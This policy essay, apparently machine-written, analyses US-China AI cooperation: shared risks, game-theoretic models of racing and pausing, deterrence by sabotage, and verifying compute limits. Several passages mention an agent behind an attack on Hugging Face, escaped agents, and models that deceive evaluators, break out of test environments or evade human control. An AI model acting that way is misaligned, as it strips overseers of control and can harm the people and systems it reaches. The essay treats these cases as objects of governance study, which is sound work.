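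The Hugging Face incident shows how long that can take. The attack ended on 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it still did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and told Hugging Face. The two companies were in the same country, and OpenAI had strong reason to explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

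The explanation might not satisfy a rival government. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. The victim would need evidence, such as the agent's logs, but the other government might not want to hand over records that reveal how its best models work.

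This risk meets all three conditions. A mistaken war would harm both countries, and neither can prevent one by improving only its own systems, because the other's error could start it. The two governments accepted part of this reasoning when they agreed in 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

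The evidence of a shared interest is still only moderate. Xiao and LaRoche argue from hypothetical cases, and the Hugging Face attack involved no military system. Both states want to avoid an accidental war, but each may also want systems that make one more likely, because armies have a reason to accept some risk of error when a faster system may give them an advantage in battle.

### One state's deliberate use of AI against the other

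The risk that one state will use AI to attack the other fails the second condition, because the attacker expects to gain. It also fails the third, because the attacker could prevent the harm by not attacking.

Sherman writes that the Chinese government already uses AI agents in offensive cyber operations and AI to control combat drones. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that people in industry and government regard Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Each state has an interest in keeping such abilities and denying them to the other.

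Rivals can agree to limit weapons that each would like to use, as they have in arms control treaties. But each side needs something in return for its restraint and has to check that the other complies. When the risk is an accident or a terrorist attack, a warning from one side to the other is enough to benefit both.

Cooperating against cybercrime is difficult because a model that can help a criminal hack into a power station can also help an army do it. If American and Chinese experts compared detailed results of their cyber tests, they would learn how to stop criminals, but also how well the other country could attack them. Warning the other country that an AI agent has escaped would reveal much less about those capabilities.

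### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Official and corporate documents give some evidence of whether the two sides worry about the same things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 such documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, collected in April 2024. Most dated from 2023 or later. The government documents came from a policy database and a report on AI safety in China, and the corporate ones were white papers and model release papers from AI companies. The paper leaves out international declarations to focus on what each side told its domestic audience.

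They read the documents line by line in the original languages, marked 430 passages, and sorted them by type of risk and type of governance, using a list they adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI policies at Georgetown University. For each type, two authors independently judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, then discussed any disagreements until they settled them. They did not measure how consistently different readers sorted the passages, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on their own judgment.

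| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing; outside audits; registration or licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; trial projects; controls on data and compute |

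The two sides agreed most about ordinary product quality and less about severe dangers. They also had little in common on controlling compute, whose concentration in the two countries is part of the case for governing AI between them.

Among dangerous capabilities, chemical and biological weapons produced the most agreement, but the two sides approached them differently. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it listed with gambling and pornography as illegal content. The measure in American documents was how much more a model would help an attacker than the internet already does. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to print forbidden text and still help a skilled attacker with many harmless-looking steps. A Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

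Both sides mentioned the use of AI to write or carry out cyberattacks, and both worried about the theft of model parameters. American documents contained far more about models that copy themselves or evade human control, though Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about this in China too.

The study's American and Chinese passages come from different kinds of sources. About 85% of the American passages (161 of 189) came from the executive branch, many of them from a 2023 order by President Biden that the Trump administration has since withdrawn. Almost half of the Chinese passages (115 of 241) came from companies. To some extent, the study therefore compares the Biden administration with Chinese industry. It is useful evidence that experts in both countries know about the same dangers, but weak evidence of what either government wants in late 2026.

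### What officials have said since

Chinese officials used to show little interest in the risk of humans losing control of AI. Four people who attended the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of his address at the Shanghai conference to AI safety, and Xiao quotes him as urging countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". A Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is more detailed. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that it names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The last of these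 closely matches the Hugging Face incident. But the framework is non-binding guidance.

The American position changed too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but that it had not seemed particularly interested. The newspaper reports that alarm in both capitals over Mythos led to new discussions in the spring of 2026. In November, according to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

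Xi and Bessent use similar words but may not mean the same thing by them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content than on dangerous abilities. A Chinese official who calls a model controllable may partly mean that it will not criticise the Communist Party. The framework's references to deception and escape are better evidence of a common concern, because they name behaviour that engineers in both countries could test for.

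### Whether suspicion cancels a shared interest

The main objection is that each government sees the other as the source of the danger. In July 2026 Bessent accused Chinese companies of stealing from American models and threatened sanctions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. He said officials had found watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, replied in Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) that such accusations reflect American anxiety and a "technological hegemony mindset".

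Each side also suspects that the other's models are a security risk. Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. A government with these suspicions may prefer to weaken the other side rather than work with it. Sullivan says that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The export controls make that view understandable.

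A common argument is that rivals can share interests without trusting each other. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety to prevent accidental detonations while they were still rivals. Neither had to trust the other's intentions, because an accident by either would have harmed both.

Believing that the other country's AI is dangerous can be a reason to cooperate. If Washington thinks Chinese models have poor safeguards, it should want Chinese developers to test them better. In July, while complaining about copying, Bessent said that Chinese models must meet the same standard as American ones. The same demand about safety tests would be a reasonable subject for talks.

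This reply works well for accidents and for attacks by non-state groups, because each country is safer if the other has better safeguards. It works less well when a government thinks it can protect itself by holding its rival back. Washington can do this to some extent by restricting the chips that Chinese developers use. But Chinese models are only months behind American ones on cyber tests, so the controls have not delayed dangerous skills for long. Beijing has no comparable control over American developers, and it cannot make their tests safer without Washington's help.

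## Why two leading states might agree, and why inequality makes it harder

Two governments can fear the same danger and fail to agree, because each weighs a deal against its chances of winning a race. Two states should find a deal more easily than fifty. But much of the reasoning for this depends on the two being roughly equal, and the United States and China are not.

### Why small numbers help

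The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups provide too little of anything that benefits all their members, including those who don't contribute. Suppose a country loses 30 by slowing its AI developers, and this makes the world safer by an amount worth 100, shared equally among the countries in the group. In a group of two, the country's share is 50, so it gains from restraint even if the other does nothing. In a group of fifty, its share is 2, so it would rather leave restraint to the others.

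Free riding is also easier to see in a small group. If one of two countries breaks its promise, half of the restraint disappears and the other knows whom to blame. Bargaining is simpler too, since two governments have one relationship to manage, while fifty have 1,225, one for each pair.

Hostile states can still reach agreements. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) cites Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Gan adds, following Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake.

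Some problems remain even when only a few states need to agree. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into each state's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to keep military systems recognisable. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts.

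Olson also argued that in unequal groups, the largest member often gets so much of the benefit that it provides most of the shared good itself, while smaller members contribute little. The United States could end up providing most of the safeguards against runaway agents in this way, because it can prevent more accidents than China can. Slowing down is different because the United States might also lose its lead.

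### An illustrative bargain

A simple model shows how inequality affects willingness to agree. All of its numbers are illustrative. Winning the AI race is worth 100 to a state, and losing it is worth 0. A disaster costs each side 1,000, whoever causes it. If both states hold back, each gets 0. A state that has a chance *q* of winning a race with disaster risk *p* expects

value of racing = *q* × 100 − *p* × 1,000

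and prefers mutual restraint when *p* is greater than *q* × 100 ÷ 1,000. If each state has a 50% chance of winning, both prefer restraint once the risk exceeds 5%. If the leader has a 90% chance, it holds out until the risk exceeds 9%, while the laggard would already stop at anything above 1%.

This assumes that restraint leaves the two states equally well off. An agreement that stopped both at their current level would let the leader keep its better models and the military and commercial advantages that come with them. Suppose that preserving this lead is worth 60 to the leader and −60 to the laggard. The leader then prefers restraint when the risk exceeds (90 − 60) ÷ 1,000 = 3%, and the laggard only when it exceeds (10 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 7%.

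| Case | Leader agrees above | Laggard agrees above | Both agree above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of winning | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Leader has a 90% chance, restraint worth 0 to both | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Leader has a 90% chance, restraint freezes its lead | 3% | 7% | 7% |

At a 6% risk of disaster, two equal states would agree but two unequal ones would not, even though a disaster would be just as bad. Either of the unequal states might refuse, depending on the terms, because the leader resists giving up its advantage and the laggard resists making that advantage permanent.

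Compensation could solve this. If the leader gave the laggard something worth 20, the frozen lead would be worth 40 and −40, and both states would again agree above 5%. In practice, the obvious compensation would be advanced chips, which Washington is trying to keep from China. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States "should not even be contemplating" a trade of better chips for limits on China's open-source models. Inequality is therefore a bigger obstacle between the United States and China than in the model, because the United States doesn't want to give the compensation China most wants.

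Overconfidence makes a deal even harder. According to VOA, McGuire said at a panel that the United States has an advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 90% and Beijing puts its own at 40%. Beijing would refuse to freeze the American lead until the risk exceeded 10%. Compensation would help less, because the two governments together expect to win 130 from a prize of 100. No division of the prize could satisfy both at a risk below 6.5%.

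The model may also understate how bad losing would be for the laggard. If losing were worth −100 because the winner could dominate the loser, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would expect −80 from a race even without a disaster. It would accept a frozen lead, worth −60 to it, at any level of risk, and the leader would agree if the risk were above 2%. A laggard that expects to lose badly should therefore want an agreement more than the leader does. China's reluctance to slow down makes more sense if Beijing thinks it can catch up, or doubts that losing would be so bad.

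### Why promises are not enough

Even when both states prefer mutual restraint, each may do better by racing in secret while the other stops. Suppose again that the two states are equal, and that the risk of disaster is 8% if both race and 4% if only one does. A state that races alone is sure to win, so it expects 100 − 40 = 60. If both race, each expects 50 − 80 = −30.

| What one state expects | If the other stops | If the other races |
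|---|---|---|
| It stops | 0 | −40 |
| It races | 60 | −30 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same pattern in a model of two equal countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. When the perceived downsides exceed the advantage of coming first, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate.

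In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather stop if it were sure that the other would too. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race for it would also raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. In the example above, cheating is no longer a state's best choice once racing alone carries more than a 10% risk of disaster.

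Which game the two governments are in affects what an agreement needs. In a trust dilemma, reassurance may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state also needs a way to catch cheating and respond. Suppose that a state that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, so that both end up in the race worth −30. If the chance of discovery is *d*, the cheater expects

60 × (1 − *d*) − 30 × *d* = 60 − 90 × *d*

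which is negative once *d* exceeds two-thirds. Checks can therefore miss some cheating and still deter it, as long as they work quickly enough for the other state to respond.

### What race models imply about a lead

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), suggests that a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team can improve its chance of winning only by taking more risk.

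A successful project is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, each settles on

safety = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is smaller

where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% risk of disaster and five have an 80% risk. This is another reason to prefer fewer competitors.

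If every team knows everyone's ability, the leader cuts safety only as much as it must to stay ahead. Its safety is its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity. With full enmity, a lead of 0.7 gives a 30% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% risk. The average risk for two teams rises from 50% when they know nothing to 67% when they know everything. This is a problem for proposals to have rivals share what they know about their AI models. But the result concerns knowledge of each other's strength, and the model doesn't include an agreement whose terms the teams could check.

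The main objection, from Abraham and colleagues, is that the model leaves out what motivates countries to invest in the race. The model's payoffs also make a disaster no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, so a losing state has little reason to stop racing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a disaster to be much worse than losing. In their model, each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down but doesn't take it out of the competition. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

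*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ *σ*)) × *r* − 1

Here *C* is the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely, *W* is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, *σ* is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and *r* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, two equal states pause if *C* is at least 1.6. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it pauses whatever the value of *C*, but its rival pauses only if *C* is at least 3.7.

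Roussel and colleagues call the range between these thresholds "Subversion", because the leader stops and the laggard uses the opportunity to overtake. As in the frozen-lead example, the laggard is the reluctant party, but here it refuses because a cautious leader is easier to beat. A smaller prize helps, because the laggard's threshold drops to about 2.3 if *W* falls to 0.7. The model is limited because it assumes that each state chooses only once and that both see the risk in the same way. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

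### How long an unequal agreement could last

Inequality helps an agreement in one way, because a large lead gives the leader time to respond if the follower cheats. Gan models a pause in which the follower starts six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

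The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips and a programme that starts later has more compute. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Both states have to pay for monitoring, and they need more of it as the time to respond gets shorter. In Gan's example, monitoring is worth its cost only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the agreement can last for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement.

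If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin with monitoring at its original cost. By this measure, China's shortage of chips makes a pause safer for the United States.

An uneven prize makes an agreement harder to sustain. Gan assumes that an agreement leaves each country with the share of strategic control it would win in a race. A country with a small share then gains little from cooperation and a lot from a successful secret advance. If the leader would win 60% of control instead of 50%, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. At 65%, by the same formulas, it could not start without cheaper monitoring. The benefit of more time could therefore easily disappear if Beijing expected the United States to win most of the prize.

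Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the most important ones, so the exact number of months matters less than the direction of each effect. The example also gives China 12 months to respond to American cheating. If that response time also shrank, and a secret American advance equal to 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, the agreement would last only 12.4 months. The threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race during the first six months, so monitoring cannot deter anyone in that period.

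### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary pause could work, because militaries want many of the capabilities that would trigger the pause and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect threats of sabotage to restrain the two powers instead, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

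A state that sees a rival close to dominance, or close to losing control of its AI, would first spy on the rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training run, openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb it. Because every government expects this, none tries to get far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because large data centres are hard to protect and building one underground could take three to five times as long as building above ground. To keep a conflict limited, they want states to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

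The proposal matters for an unequal pair because a country with a tenth of the world's compute may still be able to disable a rival's data centre through sabotage. If this threat cut the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 45% in the illustrative bargain, the leader would accept equal restraint once the risk exceeded 4.5%, rather than 9%. The laggard would have gained bargaining power without adding any compute.

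The main objection is that the threat may be less justified and harder to control than the nuclear one. In Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could still destroy each other even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be roughly as capable as people across most tasks. An attacker could not realistically test a plan to disarm a nuclear rival, and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. A country that fell behind in AI would then be safe from invasion and have less reason to risk war by attacking data centres.

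Karl Mueller replies in effect that beliefs matter more than the facts, because a government that fears losing its deterrent may attack even if the fear is mistaken. He adds that many attacks could stay hidden, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard hidden sabotage as an advantage, because it causes less diplomatic trouble. But training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that knows its rival practises sabotage could mistake a software fault for an attack.

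### What the 1972 agreement shows about parity

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons. It froze long-range missile launchers for five years, at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number because it had more bombers and many of its missiles carried several warheads each, which gave it about twice as many warheads. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads. A separate treaty signed the same day set equal limits on missile defences, which kept each side able to retaliate.

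The two arsenals were therefore unequal in almost every category but roughly balanced overall. Even so, the unequal launcher limits led Congress to ask that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments settled on equal ceilings for the next agreement.

An earlier failure is better evidence that a freeze needs rough parity. In January 1964, when the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic nuclear forces. Moscow did not accept the freeze, which would have made its inferiority permanent. It signed one in 1972, after a huge build-up had brought it to rough parity. By then, however, both sides could also count launchers by satellite, without letting inspectors in.

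The superpowers did reach other agreements while they were unequal. In 1963 they set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Neither agreement fixed the size of the two arsenals. The Cold War record suggests that unequal rivals can agree to reduce accidents and other specific dangers, but the weaker one will resist a freeze.

For AI, much depends on what an agreement limits. A freeze on compute at today's levels would lock in an American lead of about seven to one, which looks more like 1964 than 1972. China also has no obvious advantage, like the American warheads of 1972, large enough to offset its shortage of compute. A common ceiling on a dangerous capability would treat the two countries more equally, because Chinese models are only months behind. But American developers would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while the Chinese caught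 up, so Washington would probably be the reluctant party.

### Positions on slowing down and keeping a lead

McGuire wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can while talking to China about safety. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he doesn't expect tougher export controls to rule out cooperation, and that he wants to keep the controls out of the safety talks. According to VOA, he thinks the limited results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, though dialogue could still build some confidence.

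A larger lead could make Beijing more willing to agree by convincing it that China could not catch up. In the illustrative bargain, if China's estimate of its chances falls from 40% to 10%, the risk threshold at which it accepts a frozen lead falls from 10% to 7%. But freezing a larger lead is also worse for China. If China's loss from the freeze rose from 60 to 90, the threshold would return to 10%. The controls could easily harden Beijing's position.

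Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants to keep the American lead, but he would use it to slow down AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic has called for AI companies to agree as soon as possible on a way to slow down together that is lawful and that outsiders could verify.

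Gan's model gives Amodei's approach some support. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Pausing alone for 12 months also uses up the leader's whole lead. If the United States paused any longer in this scenario, China would overtake it unless China paused too.

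The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to keep AI under control lack time more than chips, energy or money, and it wants the two countries to work together to gain more time. It proposes that the governments define which threats would justify slowing down, set up a working group on pacing and publish their research on controlling AI. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center sees a possible opening, since Bessent's reason would no longer apply if China agreed to pause, but it admits that his position might not change.

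Some analysts doubt that slower is safer. Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do. A faster and more open race might then be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security.

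Beijing suspects that talk of safety is a way to hold China back, and it says the same of the chip controls. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two principles that many observers read as China's conditions: the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first show that its rules bind American companies. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States already restricts its own models more than Chinese ones.

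The suspicion about chips is harder to answer. If export controls stayed in place during a slowdown, American computing power would keep growing faster than China's, and China would be further behind when the slowdown ended. McGuire's wish to keep the controls out of the safety talks therefore suits the United States better than China. A narrow limit on specific dangers may be easier for Beijing to accept, since the Chinese side has also raised joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

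MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the bargaining problem by having each government take only the steps it considers worthwhile whatever the other does. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons, in which neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Such parallel steps don't require parity between the two states or compensation for either. They are unlikely to produce a long slowdown, though, because each government would want to know that the other was slowing down too.

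## How concentrated computing power could help check an agreement

Most proposals for verifying compliance with an AI agreement rely on compute, because chips are much harder to hide than software or ideas. With today's methods, inspectors could roughly confirm the number of chips a country has declared, but could learn much less about what those chips are doing.

### Why compute is easier to monitor than ideas

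The chips that train a frontier model fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town, so they are harder to hide than a training method, which can fit in a short document, or a finished model, which can fit on a hard drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the case for monitoring these chips, drawing on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a physical site, and excludable because governments can stop a buyer from getting chips. It is also quantifiable because anyone who knows the number and type of chips can estimate how much training they could do.

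Very few companies make AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries control. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This would be easiest for American designs, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. SMIC makes Huawei's chips, so Beijing would have to let inspectors into Chinese factories too.

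### Declaring chips and sites

In a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

- Did the declared chips do the work that their owners reported?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do any other large-scale work?
- Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared?

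Checking an agreement would start with owners of large numbers of chips declaring where the chips are and, in a stricter scheme, what they use them for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up a register of chips in less than a year. They knew of no central record of existing chips, and public data have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper calls these chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

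A list of sites is less sensitive than a list of what each site does. The list of sites could still help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A complete declaration by China would also include smuggled chips, and the United States could use it to trace the smugglers. China would therefore have good reason to leave those chips out unless the United States promised not to use declarations to enforce its export controls.

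### Confirming the declarations

Inspectors could use simple methods to check a declared site, such as comparing the identification numbers of randomly chosen chips with the register and installing cameras to make sure that nobody removes chips between visits. The START nuclear arms treaty set a precedent by letting inspectors keep a permanent watch at the gates of missile factories. But inspecting a data centre would reveal how a company lays out and connects its chips. Some data centres also run classified government networks, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than open every large data centre to inspection.

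Inspections cannot find undeclared sites, but each country can search for them by satellite without the other's permission. Data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. This threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

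Epoch AI has so far located facilities that hold only 15% of the world's AI chips, partly because it looked only for large ones. Intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can, but a government may also try to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

Governments can also use informants and intercepted communications. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and banned interference with that monitoring. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. It is unclear how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation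 and how loyal they are.

A right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice would also help, but governments may hesitate to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

### Checking what the largest sites do

The hardest step is finding out what declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each verification measure would take to get ready. Ansari rated measures as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative.

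| Measure | Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) | Ansari (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect sites and count chips | Less than 1 year | Deployable now |
| Register chips and their locations | Less than 1 year | Near-term |
| Locate chips by how quickly they answer a signal | 2–4 years | Near-term in software; secure hardware needs research |
| Attach a secure device that monitors a chip's work | Less than 2 years for one design | Needs research |

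Measures that locate chips are much closer to ready than those that monitor what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the monitoring device in less than two years. Almost a year and a half later, Ansari still listed such devices among ideas without a working prototype.

Features built into the chips could be more secure but would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years before enough chips had them, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if work started now. By then China may depend much less on foreign suppliers, which would give other countries less influence over how Chinese chips are made.

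The best-known way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and training data. Inspectors choose one copy, repeat the next stretch of training on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the developer very probably did the training it declared. Inspectors then add up the confirmed work at the site and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. If the difference is less than the computing needed for the smallest forbidden run, they can rule out a violation at that site.

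This method would put a developer's most valuable secrets at risk, because the trusted computers need the model's parameters, code and data. Scher and Thiergart think governments could come to consider these as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. In principle, the computers could keep the data encrypted and report only whether the run matched. Some AI chips already support this through a feature called confidential computing, which Britain's AI Security Institute has used in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break current versions, and Ansari reports that these versions do not yet work for jobs spread across many chips.

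Inspectors could learn some less sensitive facts from outside the chips. In cooperative tests, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to mislead it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. An operator could divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' text questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

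The limits would also slow some permitted work, such as making images and video. Scher and Thiergart still think the limits may be among the most effective options if governments need a measure soon. Ansari is more doubtful, because researchers are finding ways to train models with much less communication between chips.

Both governments would also have to trust the equipment, and each has little reason to trust a monitoring feature inside the other country's chips. A separate device that both sides have examined avoids part of this problem, and engineers could add it to existing chips.

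### Responding to a violation

Most suspicions will be ambiguous at first. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question, and finally impose partial penalties. Their responses to a serious violation include sanctions, export controls and ending the government's own compliance. Governments already have these tools, but using them may expose secrets, because an accuser may have to reveal how it found out about a violation to convince other countries.

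A scheme deters cheating only as well as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 50% chance of finding a hidden site. A government that wants to cheat will use a hidden site, so the 50% chance is the one that matters. That would be too low to deter cheating in the earlier example of two equal states, where the other side needed more than a two-thirds chance of discovering it in time.

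Using several methods at once can raise a low chance of detection. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden site, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Real methods are unlikely to be fully independent. A project that few people know about, for example, is harder for both whistleblowers and spies to expose.

### How accurate a count would have to be

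Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that, somewhat more than the third assumed for Horinger. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would perform

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

A banned run of that length would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 H100-equivalents

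The 90% confidence interval for China's smuggled stock at the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference between the two ends, about 1.3 million, is enough for

1,300,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 45 runs

at the same time. Even if Washington knew the exact number of chips that China had bought legally, made or rented, it could not tell from the total whether China had enough others for dozens of banned runs.

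This does not mean that China could secretly carry out 45 such runs, because its smuggled chips belong to many buyers and most are probably busy with other work. But counting a country's chips cannot rule out a single run of this size, so inspectors would also have to find large groups of chips and check what they do.

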